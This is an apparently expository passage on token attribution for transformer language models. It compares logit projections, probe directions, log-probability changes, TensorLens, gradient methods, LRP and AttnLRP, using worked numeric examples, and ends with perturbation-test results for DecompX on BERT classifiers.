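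For real text, Hong and colleagues show the scores for the answer "Germany" after a sentence that begins "The artist lives in Berlin, the capital". "Capital" scores 5.27, "Berlin" 3.48 and "artist" 1.14. Their formula takes the dot product of the answer word's vector with the unnormalized output state, although they describe the model as having a final normalization. Dividing by the normalization's common scale would not change the ranking, but multiplying by its learned vector $\gamma$ could, because $\gamma$ stretches some coordinates more than others. For an answer word with the vector $(1,1)$, A and B score 4 and 0. If $\gamma$ is $(0.5,2)$, they score 3.5 and −1.5 before division by the common scale.

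### One logit or a difference between two

Like direct logit attributions, token scores for a single logit mean little by themselves, because softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits. For example, let $d_{\text{are}}=(1,0)$ and $d_{\text{is}}=(0,1)$. A and B then contribute 3 and 1 to the logit of "are". Adding the same vector $q=(0,2)$ to every word's direction leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it turns $d_{\text{are}}$ into $(1,2)$, and the contributions become 5 and −1. The logit is still 4, but B now seems to count against "are". The difference $d_{\text{are}}-d_{\text{is}}$ is $(1,-1)$ in both versions, so A and B each score 2 on it either way. The sign of a raw logit score is therefore unreliable, as is the score's percentage of the logit. A score for a logit difference has a reliable sign, which is positive if the token's contribution favors the first word over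 the second.

The choice of the second word determines what the scores explain. After "The keys to the cabinet", comparing "are" with "is" shows which tokens determined the verb's number, so "keys" should score high. Comparing "are" with "were" instead shows which tokens determined the tense, which "keys" does little to determine.

When no single alternative stands out, one can center over the vocabulary by subtracting the average direction:

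$$s_{k,w}=\Big(d_w-\frac1V\sum_{v}d_v\Big)\cdot x_{i\leftarrow k}^L ,$$

where $V$ is the number of words. This also cancels any shared vector $q$, but it compares the word with an average in which every rare name and word fragment counts equally. Suppose a token adds 3 to the logit of "are", 4 to that of "is" and nothing to the other 50,000 words. Its centered score for "are" is practically 3, while its score for "are" against "is" is −1. It favors plural and singular verbs over everything else, and singular verbs a little more.

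A single projection can carry mostly generic content. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, applied the logit lens to Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, after the prompts "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". In the middle layers, both states gave mostly words that would fit almost anywhere, such as "not" and "more". Projecting the first state minus the second gave "delicious" and "flavor". Tuomi's differences are between two texts rather than two words, and the examples are the most illustrative of several hundred, so they support the use of contrasts only indirectly.

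Word frequency may be part of the generic content. The LessWrong post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* tested a relative of the logit lens and found a correlation of 0.656 between the lens's shared bias term and the logarithm of word frequency. According to the post, a lens can score well just by predicting common tokens. Centering over the vocabulary wouldn't remove this preference for common words from token scores, because they would still score above average. Comparing two equally common words would remove most of it.

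### Projection on a probe or feature direction

The direction doesn't have to belong to a word. A linear probe is a classifier that tries to read some property from a hidden state $x$ by computing $v\cdot x+c$, where $v$ and $c$ come from training on labeled examples. Hong and colleagues split its output among the input tokens:

$$v\cdot x_i^l=\sum_k v\cdot x_{i\leftarrow k}^l .$$

This works at any layer $l$ that the decomposition has reached. In a model with biases, the sum must also include the term $v\cdot b_i^l$, and the probe's own constant $c$ isn't attributed to any token. The same formula applies to sparse autoencoder features, which are also directions in the hidden states. If the autoencoder passes the projection through an activation function, the token scores add up to the value before that function.

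Hong and colleagues used a probe for untruthful states to decide which tokens to mask in prompts that contain false information. An earlier method, TACS, masks each token based on the probe's reading at that token's position. But the state at "capital" may look untruthful because of information it received from "Berlin", a problem that also affects attention weights. Projecting the contribution vectors instead traces the information to the token through which it entered the model.

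In their example, which ends in a false statement about Berlin and France, "capital" has an average score of −8.25 over the layers, "Berlin" −2.02 and the marker at the start of the text +1.29. The meaning of the signs depends on which class the probe counts as positive, and whoever trains it can choose either. The size of the scores depends on the length of $v$. Multiplying a probe's vector and constant by ten leaves the boundary between the classes unchanged but multiplies the scores by ten. If each layer has its own probe, an average over layers therefore gives the most weight to the probes with the longest vectors, unless one rescales them first.

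### Change in log probability

Oh and Schuler measure the effect on the next word's probability instead of its logit. They subtract token $k$'s contributions from all the logits at once, apply softmax to what is left, and compare the result with the original probability of the word. Let $c_v$ be the token's contribution to the logit of word $v$. Their score is

$$\Delta\mathrm{LP}_k(w)=\log_2P(w)-\log_2P_{\setminus k}(w),\qquad P_{\setminus k}=\operatorname{softmax}(z_i-c).$$

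A score of 1 means that the subtraction would halve the probability of $w$. The calculation doesn't rerun the model without the token, so the attention weights and other frozen quantities still reflect its presence.

Writing out the two softmax functions shows how the score relates to the logit scores:

$$\Delta\mathrm{LP}_k(w)=\frac{1}{\ln 2}\Big(c_w+\ln\sum_vP(v)\,e^{-c_v}\Big).$$

For small contributions, the bracket is close to $c_w-\sum_vP(v)\,c_v$. This is a centered logit score, but the average weights each word by its probability, so the comparison is mainly with words to which the model assigned high probability. A constant added to every $c_v$ cancels.

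Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 60% and "is" 40%, with almost nothing left for other words. Without the contribution of the token that adds 3 to the logit of "are" and 4 to that of "is", the probability of "are" would be 80%, so the token's log-probability score is −0.42 bits. Its score after centering over the vocabulary was +3. The signs differ because the centered score compares "are" with the average of 50,000 words, where "is" has little weight, while the log probability depends almost entirely on how "are" compares with "is".

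The scores of different context tokens don't add up to the total change in log probability. Suppose two tokens each add 4 to the logit of "are" and nothing to that of "is", the only other possible next word. The model gives "are" a probability of 99.97%. Subtracting either contribution leaves 98.2%, so each token scores 0.026 bits. Subtracting both leaves 50%, a change of one bit. So when either of two tokens is enough to support a prediction, both can look unimportant even though their logit scores are large. A context token's scores do add up across the words of a phrase that follows the context, because the log probability of a phrase is the sum of the log probabilities of its words.

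Scores can be negative, as the example with "are" and "is" shows. In a preliminary analysis, Oh and Schuler found negative scores much less common than positive ones and saw no easily interpretable relation between the tokens that had them and the predicted word, so they focused on high scores. This suited their aim of finding the words that drive predictions, but someone looking for tokens that made the predicted word less likely would need the negative scores.

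### TensorLens's three contractions

Atad and colleagues start from the tensor, whose slice $\mathcal{T}_{ij}$ is the $d\times d$ matrix that the frozen model applies to token $j$'s embedding on its way to position $i$. They propose three ways to contract each slice to a number:

$$T_{ij}^{\text{norm}}=\lVert\mathcal{T}_{ij}\rVert_2,\qquad T_{ij}^{\text{IO}}=x_i^L\cdot\mathcal{T}_{ij}\,x_j^0,\qquad T_{w,ij}^{\text{CLS}}=u_w\cdot\mathcal{T}_{ij}\,x_j^0 .$$

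Since $\mathcal{T}_{ij}\,x_j^0$ is token $j$'s contribution vector, the second and third contractions are familiar. The input-output contraction is the projection on the output state, and the class contraction is the projection on a word or class. In a model that normalizes the output state once more before the unembedding, $d_w$ has to take the place of $u_w$. To find what the scores add up to, take the dot product of $x_i^L=\sum_j\mathcal{T}_{ij}\,x_j^0+B_i$ with $x_i^L$ and with $u_w$:

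$$\sum_jT_{ij}^{\text{IO}}=\lVert x_i^L\rVert^2-x_i^L\cdot B_i,\qquad \sum_jT_{w,ij}^{\text{CLS}}=u_w\cdot x_i^L-u_w\cdot B_i .$$

Leaving out the bias terms, Atad and colleagues derive the sums as the logit and the squared norm of the output state. In a model with biases, the bias terms have to be added separately to reach these totals.

The norm contraction measures the size of the map from one position to another, without the embedding $x_j^0$. A large map produces a small contribution if the embedding is short or points in a direction that the map shrinks. In the earlier two-token example, the slices for position 2 were identical, so any matrix norm gives the tokens equal scores. Their contribution vectors were $(1.5,1.5)$ and $(0,0.75)$, with lengths 2.12 and 0.75, so the norms of the contributions give them 74% and 26%.

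In models that normalize before each sublayer, the norm contraction can also give tokens with short embeddings scores that are too high. If we halve an embedding, the first layer's attention heads still receive the same normalized vector, so they pass on the same information. But the map from the embedding to their output doubles, because it contains the factor $1/\sigma$ and $\sigma$ has halved.

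Neither the paper nor its code repository's README specifies which matrix norm is used. The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ usually means the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector, and the paper's appendix uses it that way for the whole tensor. Many programmers would instead compute the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which reflects how much the matrix stretches vectors on average over all directions. The two norms can rank tokens differently. For example, a map that doubles every two-dimensional vector has a spectral norm of 2 and a Frobenius norm of 2.83, while a map that multiplies the first coordinate by 2.5 and erases the second has a value of 2.5 for both.

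### A few very large coordinates

Ferrando and colleagues distrusted the L2 norm partly because a few coordinates have enormous values. These coordinates, known as massive activations, can also determine the result of a projection. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that they are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size in their layer.

If a state has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1, projecting onto it has much the same effect as reading off the large coordinate. A token that supplies 5 of that coordinate's 1,000 and nothing else scores 5,000, which is more than the 4,095 scored by a token that supplies all the other coordinates.

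Such scores would reveal little about the text, because massive activations hardly depend on it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found in Qwen3-4B that once a massive activation appears, the state containing it has nearly the same direction for different inputs, and its L2 norm stays stable through the middle layers. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), massive activations appear in early layers of GPT-style and vision transformers, then travel along the residual stream. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced them to a particular MLP, which produces them when one coordinate of its input exceeds a certain level.

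Changing the architecture may not eliminate massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the answer. A massive activation still formed inside that channel, in a fixed dimension and at the first token as usual.

These studies measured activations, not attribution scores, so it is an open question how much the scores are affected in practice. The effect probably depends on position. In Phi-2, Tuomi measured a norm of 941 for the first token's state at layer 8, compared with about 45 for the others. When a head at a later position reads the first token, normalization divides that token's state by a large $\sigma$, which keeps the outlier from dominating the later position. This does not help the scores for the state at the first position itself. In a left-to-right model this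 matters little, since that state depends only on the first token. It can matter more in BERT-style classifiers, which usually take their prediction from a special token at the first position that collects information from the whole text.

Two observations come closer to showing an effect on projections. Tuomi changed "The" to "the" at the start of only one of the two hot dog prompts, and at layer 20 the highest food word fell from rank 3 to rank 12. The massive activation at the first token may explain this, but Tuomi also found that differences early in a text give less clear results even where the norm is ordinary. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* reports that a lens made sparse by magnitude thresholding appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers but produced only nine different top predictions. The post concludes that the threshold had selected outlier dimensions rather than structure.

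Using the L1 norm, as ALTI does, reduces the problem for lengths. For projections on words, a logit difference helps if the two words have similar entries in the large coordinate, since those entries then cancel. For projections on the output state, one can give each coordinate $c$ a weight $\omega_c$, such as one divided by the square of its typical size:

$$s_k=\sum_c\omega_c\,(x_i^L)_c\,(x_{i\leftarrow k}^L)_c .$$

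Apart from the bias term, these scores add up to the weighted squared length of the state, $\sum_c\omega_c\,(x_i^L)_c^2$, so any choice of weights preserves completeness. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, a weight of one millionth on the large coordinate reduces the first token's score from 5,000 to 0.005 and leaves the other token's score at 4,095.

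## How do the scores relate to gradients and relevance propagation?

Projecting the contribution vectors onto a word's direction splits the word's logit among the input tokens. Gradient-based methods and relevance propagation also give each token a score for a chosen logit, but without computing contribution vectors. Their scores are closely related to the decomposition scores and differ mostly because the methods hold different quantities constant.

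### Three scores from the gradient

The gradient of a logit $z$ with respect to a token's embedding, $\nabla_k z$, lists how fast the logit would rise with each of the embedding's $d$ coordinates. There are three common ways to turn it into a score:

$$\text{gradient norm}=\lVert\nabla_k z\rVert,\qquad \text{input}\times\text{gradient}=x_k^0\cdot\nabla_k z,$$

$$\text{integrated gradients}=(x_k^0-\bar{x}_k)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_k z\big(\bar{X}+\alpha(X^0-\bar{X})\big)\,d\alpha .$$

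The gradient norm measures how sensitive the logit is to a token and has no sign. Input × gradient has a sign and accounts for the embedding's size. If the embedding grew by 1%, the logit would change by about 1% of this score.

When integrated gradients is applied to a whole model, the baseline $\bar{X}$ can set every embedding to zero. The scores add up to the difference between the logits of the real text and those of the baseline, and averaging the gradient takes one backward pass for each step between the two inputs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* leaves the method out of its comparison because users have to choose the baseline and the number of steps, usually without ground truth to guide them.

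Input × gradient and integrated gradients give different scores for the product $f=x_1x_2$. At $x_1=3$ and $x_2=2$, its value is 6 and its gradient is $(2,3)$. Input × gradient gives 6 to each factor, for a total of 12, because it credits each factor with the whole product. Integrated gradients from zero gives 3 to each. An attention head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, so input × gradient can overcount there too.

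### The gradient of an attention head

Let $v_k=W_{OV}\hat{x}_k$ be the transformed vector of position $k$, and let $s_{ik}$ be its attention score before softmax. The head's output is $o_i=\sum_k a_{ik}v_k$. Both factors depend on $\hat{x}_k$, so the product rule gives two terms for any position $k$ other than $i$:

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial\hat{x}_k}=a_{ik}W_{OV}+a_{ik}\,(v_k-o_i)\Big(\frac{\partial s_{ik}}{\partial\hat{x}_k}\Big)^{\top}.$$

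The frozen decomposition contains only the first term and omits the second, which describes how the attention weights change. Raising $s_{ik}$ gives position $k$ more weight and takes weight from all the others, so the output moves from its current average $o_i$ toward $v_k$.

Since $s_{ik}$ is linear in $\hat{x}_k$ when there are no biases, multiplying by the input turns the two terms into

$$a_{ik}v_k+a_{ik}\,s_{ik}\,(v_k-o_i).$$

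Position $i$ receives a further share because it supplies the query, and this share equals the sum of the second terms over all $k$. Altogether the positions get

$$o_i+2\sum_k a_{ik}\,s_{ik}\,(v_k-o_i)=o_i+2\operatorname{Cov}_{a_i}(s,v),$$

where the covariance treats the attention weights as probabilities. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived this relation. They state it for centered inputs, but both extra sums equal the covariance without that assumption. The covariance is unlikely to be zero, since the attention scores and the value vectors are functions of the same states.

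Suppose an attention head reads two tokens with scores of 2.1 and 1, which softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the tokens' transformed vectors measure 4 and 2 along a word's direction, the head adds 3.5 to that word's logit. With the attention weights held fixed, 3 of this is attributed to the first token and 0.5 to the second. Input × gradient attributes 3.79 and 0.13 to them, plus 0.41 to the position that supplied the query. The total is 4.33, which is 0.83 more than the head contributed.

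### Why normalization makes ordinary scores cancel

Layer normalization causes a larger error in the total. Ignoring biases and the small constant that prevents division by zero, multiplying a state by any positive number $c$ leaves its normalized version unchanged. The logit is then also unchanged:

$$z(c\,x_i^L)=z(x_i^L).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ and setting $c=1$ gives

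$$x_i^L\cdot\nabla z=0 .$$

Ordinary input × gradient at the final residual state therefore sums to zero, however large the logit is. Because the contribution vectors add up to $x_i^L$, multiplying each of them by the true gradient gives token scores that also sum to zero. Holding the normalization scale fixed replaces $\nabla z$ with $d_w$, and the scores sum to the logit:

$$\sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}^L\cdot\nabla z=0,\qquad \sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}^L\cdot d_w=z .$$

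The derivative of normalization shows what is missing. For $y=(x-\mu)/\sigma$, it is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}=\frac1\sigma\Big(I-\tfrac1d\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}-\tfrac1d\,yy^{\top}\Big).$$

The frozen version omits the last term, which comes from the change in $\sigma$. The first two terms give $y$ when applied to $x$, and the last gives $-y$.

Let tokens A and B contribute $(3,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ again, and use RMSNorm, which has the same scale invariance. The state $(4,0)$ has a root mean square of 2.83. For a word with the unembedding vector $(1,1)$, the logit is 1.41, and the frozen scores are 1.41 for A and 0 for B. The true gradient is $(0,0.35)$. Its first component is zero because lengthening the state along its own direction doesn't change the logit. The dot product of this gradient with each contribution is 0.35 for A and −0.35 for B. These scores correctly measure the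 effect of slightly enlarging either contribution, but they sum to 0, so they don't divide the logit between the tokens.

In practice, normalization adds a constant $\epsilon$ to the variance, so the total isn't exactly zero. Ali and colleagues found that a fraction $\epsilon/(\epsilon+\operatorname{Var}[x])$ of the relevance remains. With $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ and a variance of 1, that is about one part in 100,000. The same algebra applies to a transformer's layer normalization, although their formulas average over tokens and layer normalization averages over the coordinates of one state.

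In a model that normalizes before each sublayer, the input × gradient scores at the embeddings need not sum to zero. If all the embeddings grew by 1%, the first attention sublayer would receive the same normalized inputs and write the same outputs, but the embeddings would make up a slightly larger part of the residual stream. The sum of the scores measures the effect of this shift on the logit, and there is no reason for it to equal the logit itself.

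Ali and colleagues compared this sum with the model's output for a sentiment classifier and for a model that classifies handwritten digits cut into patches. The sums of the ordinary scores didn't match the output of either model, and for the digits they were almost anticorrelated with it. When Ali and colleagues held the attention weights and normalization scales constant, the sums came close to the output. They attribute the remaining gap to biases, but they also left the gradient of the activation function unchanged, so for a function like GELU, the intercepts of its tangents would add to the gap.

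Integrated gradients gets the total right by construction, but normalization creates a numerical problem if the baseline is zero. Suppose an embedding's coordinates have a variance of 1 and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-5}$. When the embedding is at 2% of its full size, its normalized version is already at 98.8% of its final length. With 50 equal steps, the first attention sublayer's input therefore changes almost entirely within the first step, where the approximation to the integral is poor. Smaller embeddings or a larger $\epsilon$ make the change less abrupt.

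### The tensor as a gradient

One can also compute the frozen decomposition with gradients by differentiating the frozen model, as Golden did. An appendix by Atad and colleagues uses this to save memory. If $\widetilde{\mathcal{F}}_X$ is the model frozen at its values on the text $X$, its derivative with respect to its input is the tensor:

$$\mathcal{T}_X=\frac{\partial\widetilde{\mathcal{F}}_X(X)}{\partial X}.$$

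This follows from the form of the frozen model. Its output at position $i$ is $\sum_k\mathcal{T}_{ik}x_k^0+B_i$, where the slices $\mathcal{T}_{ik}$ and the biases $B_i$ are now constants, so the derivative with respect to $x_k^0$ is $\mathcal{T}_{ik}$. If the final normalization scale is also constant, the gradient of the logit is $\mathcal{T}_{ik}^{\top}d_w$, and

$$x_k^0\cdot\big(\mathcal{T}_{ik}^{\top}d_w\big)=d_w\cdot\big(\mathcal{T}_{ik}x_k^0\big)=d_w\cdot x_{i\leftarrow k}^L .$$

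The left side is input × gradient on the frozen model, and the right side is the projection of the contribution vector onto the word. TensorLens's class score is therefore gradient-based, although Atad and colleagues list input × gradient among existing class-specific methods and present their own as a generalized form of attention. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline would give the same numbers on the frozen model, because the gradient is constant along the path.

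This takes only a few changes to the model's code. Libraries such as PyTorch record each operation so they can differentiate it, and the `detach` command marks a number as a constant. Ali and colleagues apply it to the attention weights and the normalization scales, then run ordinary input × gradient. The model's output stays the same, and the calculation is faster because there is less to differentiate. On short film reviews, the calculation took 0.012 seconds per text, compared with 0.017 for the unmodified gradient.

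### One backward pass or a full set of vectors

A backward pass starts from $d_w$ and applies the transposed layer operators from the top down:

$$t^L=d_w,\qquad t^{l-1}=(\mathcal{T}^l)^{\top}t^l .$$

$t^L$ is zero at every position except the one whose logit we want to explain. At the input, each position $k$ has a vector $t_k^0$, and the token's score is the dot product of this vector with the token's embedding. In the earlier example with two tokens and one layer, both slices for position 2 were the matrix with rows $(1.5,0)$ and $(1.5,0.75)$. To explain the second output coordinate, we start from $(0,1)$. Multiplying by the transposed matrix gives $(1.5,0.75)$, and the dot products with the embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are 1.5 and 0.75. These are the second coordinates of the two contribution vectors.

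Jantsch and colleagues built Layer-wise Target Propagation around this reversal and call $t^l$ the effective target. The backward maps are transposes, although the paper describes them as inverses. A transpose exists even for a matrix that has no inverse. The same pass can also score attention heads and neurons. The score is the dot product of a component's output with the effective target at the point where that output is added to the residual stream. It includes the effect of later layers on the output, which direct logit attribution leaves out.

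Whether backward or forward propagation takes less computation depends on what one wants to know. One backward pass gives every token's score for one target, which can be a word, the difference between two words, a probe direction or the output state itself. Forward propagation takes far more computation than one backward pass, but it gives whole vectors, which one can then project on any number of targets. Vector norms, ALTI's distances and Oh and Schuler's change in log probability all require more than a single projection.

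DePass has no equivalent backward pass, and neither does DecompX when it divides the biases among the tokens, because their scores aren't linear in the embeddings.

### Relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for image classifiers in 2015. LRP redistributes the logit backward so that the relevance scores in each layer add up to the same total. This requirement, called conservation, amounts to completeness at every layer.

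For a linear layer with outputs $q_j=\sum_i p_iw_{ij}$, the standard rule divides each output's relevance in proportion to what the inputs supplied:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{p_iw_{ij}}{q_j+\delta\operatorname{sign}(q_j)}\,R_j .$$

The small number $\delta$ keeps the denominator away from zero. Suppose an output of 2 is the sum of two inputs' contributions, 5 and −3, and its relevance is 6. With $\delta=0$, the inputs get relevances of 15 and −9.

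We get the same result from gradients. If an output's relevance is its value times the gradient, the gradient here is 3, and multiplying it by 5 and −3 gives 15 and −9. In general, substituting $R_j=q_j\,\partial z/\partial q_j$ into the rule cancels the denominator and leaves $R_i=p_i\,\partial z/\partial p_i$. The gradient version therefore needs no stabilizer. With a stabilizer of $\delta=0.5$, the explicit rule would give 12 and −7.2, which sum to 4.8 instead of 6.

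*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* proves such equivalences for each type of layer. LRP's usual rule for activation functions passes relevance through unchanged, which in gradient terms means replacing the function's slope with $g(S)/S$, the slope of the line from the origin to $(S, g(S))$. Holding normalization scales and attention weights fixed makes the remaining operations linear layers. In PyTorch, the paper's gradient implementation ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a toolbox that computes relevance explicitly.

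LRP with these rules gives the same token scores as TensorLens's class contraction if the final normalization is also frozen and $\delta$ is zero. The version that Ali and colleagues describe, with ordinary gradients at the activation functions, matches the logit contributions in Oh and Schuler's decomposition, which uses tangents. In models with gated MLPs, they match only if both methods treat the gate the same way. According to *A Close Look*, early implementations, including that of Ali and colleagues, did not pass relevance through the MLPs, so scores from that code may not match.

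| Method | Normalization scale | Attention weights | Activation slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input × gradient | Varies | Vary | Tangent |
| Ali and colleagues | Fixed | Fixed | Tangent |
| Oh and Schuler, logit contributions | Fixed | Fixed | Tangent |
| LRP with the unchanged-relevance rule | Fixed | Fixed | Line through the origin |
| Atad and colleagues, class scores | Fixed | Fixed | Line through the origin |
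| AttnLRP | Fixed | Receive relevance | Line through the origin |

LRP scores do not estimate the gradient, although some authors use them that way. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes LRP as an input times a modified gradient and averages its absolute value as a proxy for the squared gradient of a forecasting model. But an input that is always close to zero gets almost no relevance, even if the forecast is very sensitive to it.

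### Relevance through the attention weights

LRP with fixed attention is often called CP-LRP, after the "conservative propagation" in the title of Ali and colleagues' paper. CP-LRP gives no relevance to the queries and keys, unlike AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024.

AttnLRP has two additional rules. When two quantities are multiplied, each gets half of the product's relevance. In a gated MLP, this is the same as averaging the result of holding the gate constant with that of holding the other factor constant. For softmax, AttnLRP uses input × gradient:

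$$R_{s_k}=s_k\Big(R_{a_k}-a_k\sum_jR_{a_j}\Big).$$

In the example of the head with two source tokens, half of the 3.5 goes to the value vectors and half to the attention weights. The softmax rule then turns the attention weights' half into relevance for the scores $s_k$, and the product rule divides that relevance equally between queries and keys. The table compares the result with the other methods. In the last two rows, both attention scores are higher by 10, which could happen if the tokens' keys had a component in common.

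| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Query position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attention (CP-LRP) | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 3.50 |
| Input × gradient | 3.79 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 4.33 |
| AttnLRP | 1.70 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 1.96 |
| Input × gradient, scores raised by 10 | 7.54 | −3.63 | 0.41 | 4.33 |
| AttnLRP, scores raised by 10 | 2.63 | −0.78 | 0.10 | 1.96 |

AttnLRP loses 1.54 of the head's 3.5 units of relevance. *A Close Look* defends this loss by comparing softmax to a layer with a bias. Softmax outputs positive weights even if all its inputs are zero, so part of its output can't be attributed to any input. However, the loss recurs at every head. If all the attention scores were zero, a head would pass on only half of its relevance, and a path through three such heads would keep an eighth. AttnLRP therefore tends to give less credit to information that reached the output through several heads.

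The last two rows show a problem that AttnLRP shares with input × gradient. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the attention weights or the head's output, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Yet token 2 goes from supporting the word to opposing it. The extra terms still add up to the same total, but how they divide among the tokens depends on the constant, which has no effect on the output. Fixed attention avoids this by giving the attention weights no relevance.

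Jantsch and colleagues make the division adjustable. They give the query, key and value paths weights that add up to one, and do the same for the two factors of a gated MLP. They use AttnLRP's softmax rule and acknowledge that it breaks completeness. Chen and colleagues object to LRP more generally, because different rules give different scores and there is no basis for deciding what a score means or which rule is better. Their method, UNPACK, conserves relevance except for a safeguard against small denominators, but it also relies on a convention, giving queries, keys and values a third each. They report that their results are stable under other choices.

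A related question is whether a token's position should receive relevance of its own. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) calls positional attribution "the missing ingredient for transformer explainability" in its title. How a frozen decomposition handles position depends on the architecture. If the model adds a position vector $p_k$ to a word vector $e_k$, linearity splits the token's score into

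$$d_w\cdot\mathcal{T}_{ik}e_k+d_w\cdot\mathcal{T}_{ik}p_k .$$

Models that encode position by rotating queries and keys have no separate position term when the attention weights are fixed. To give position a score in these models, a method has to propagate relevance through the queries and keys.

### How closely do the scores agree on real text?

Oh and Schuler measured how their score, the change in log probability, correlates with older scores. They ran OPT-125M on the development sections of the Wall Street Journal corpus and of CoNLL-2012, which includes English news, telephone conversations and weblogs. For each pair of predicted word and context token, they computed the average attention weight in each layer, the L1 and L2 norms of the gradient, and the same norms after multiplying the gradient elementwise by the embedding. There were about 163 million pairs for CoNLL-2012 and 26 million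 for the Wall Street Journal.

The correlations were weak in both collections, though somewhat stronger for gradients than for attention weights. Oh and Schuler explain that this is because gradients, like their decomposition, cover the entire computation from the embeddings to the output. Attention weights correlated best in the first layer, where each position still represents only its own token.

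They conclude that their score isn't redundant, which the data support. But the weak correlations don't show that decompositions and gradients measure fundamentally different things. All the gradient scores in the study are norms, so they have no sign, and they come from the ordinary model rather than the frozen one. For small contributions, the change in log probability is itself a gradient score:

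$$\Delta\mathrm{LP}_k(w)\approx x_k^0\cdot\widetilde{\nabla}_k\log_2P(w),$$

where $\widetilde{\nabla}$ is the gradient of the frozen model. The study didn't include this signed, frozen version, which should correlate much better as long as the contributions are small.

Another reason for the weak correlations, according to Oh and Schuler, is saturation. When a model is almost certain of the next word, the gradient of the log probability approaches zero, so gradient norms underestimate every context token. The formula for the gradient shows why:

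$$\nabla_k\log P(w)=\big(1-P(w)\big)\Big(\nabla_k z[w]-\sum_{v\neq w}\frac{P(v)}{1-P(w)}\nabla_k z[v]\Big).$$

The bracket compares the word with its competitors, and the factor in front shrinks as the word's probability approaches 1. In the earlier example, where two tokens each add 4 to the logit of "are", the word's probability is 99.97%, so the factor is 0.0003. Input × gradient on the log probability gives each token 0.002 bits, while subtracting the token's contribution gives 0.026 bits. Subtraction gives a larger score because it moves the model away from the point where the log probability curve is flattest.

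This argument applies to gradients of the log probability. The gradient of a logit, or of a difference between two logits, doesn't contain the factor $1-P(w)$, although it can become small for other reasons, such as a flat region of an activation function. The factor is the same for every context token, so it doesn't change their ranking for a single prediction. It matters when one pools many predictions, as Oh and Schuler did, because context tokens then get much smaller scores for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

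## Which methods find the tokens a prediction depends on?

An attribution method's scores have to be checked against the model's behavior, because comparing methods with each other can't show which of them is right. The usual check is the perturbation test, in which researchers mask the tokens that a method ranks highest, run the model again, and measure how much the prediction changes. Most of the evidence that token decompositions pick out the right tokens comes from tests like this.

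### The perturbation test

The test uses a method's scores only to put the tokens in order. The tester masks the top $K$ percent and runs the real model on the result, so the attention weights and everything else that a decomposition holds fixed can change. A common summary is the AOPC, short for area over the perturbation curve. It is the average drop in the probability of the class that the model originally predicted:

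$$\mathrm{AOPC}(K)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(P(\hat y_n\mid X_n)-P(\hat y_n\mid X_n^{(K)})\Big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts, $\hat y_n$ is the model's prediction for the full text $X_n$, and $X_n^{(K)}$ is the same text with $K$ percent of its tokens masked. Papers usually average the result over several values of $K$.

Suppose a classifier gives "Dull plot but superb acting" an 80% probability of being a positive review. A method ranks "superb" as the most relevant token, "acting" second, "plot" second to last and "dull" last. Masking "superb" lowers the probability to 30%, and masking "acting" as well lowers it to 25%. These are drops of 0.50 and 0.55 from the original probability, with an average of 0.525. In the reverse order, masking "dull" raises the probability to 95%, and masking "plot" as well brings it to 94%, for an average drop of −0.145. A good ranking gives a large average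 drop when tokens are masked most-relevant-first, and a small or negative one when they are masked least-relevant-first.

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction's probability after masking the highest-ranked tokens. Sufficiency measures how much of that probability is left when only those tokens are kept. Many papers report sufficiency as a loss of probability, so lower numbers are better.

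Hong and colleagues divide the change in probability by the original probability and take the absolute value, so a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 counts the same as a fall from 0.8 to 0.2. Chen and colleagues report the area between the two curves, which in the example would be $0.525+0.145=0.67$. Both orders mask the same number of tokens, so this measure cancels out much of the damage that any masking would do.

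### DecompX on BERT classifiers

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT-base models fine-tuned for four tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). They replaced the highest-ranked tokens with BERT's mask token. The table gives the AOPC averaged over all masking levels.

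| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with MLPs added | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Input × gradient | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX leads on every task, and by a wide margin on SST-2. Masking the lowest-ranked tokens instead hardly changed SST-2 predictions, with an average drop of −0.001 for DecompX and 0.040 for ALTI. If we subtract each task's drops for the lowest-ranked tokens from those in the table, DecompX's lead over the best other method grows on all four tasks, from 0.211 to 0.252 on SST-2.

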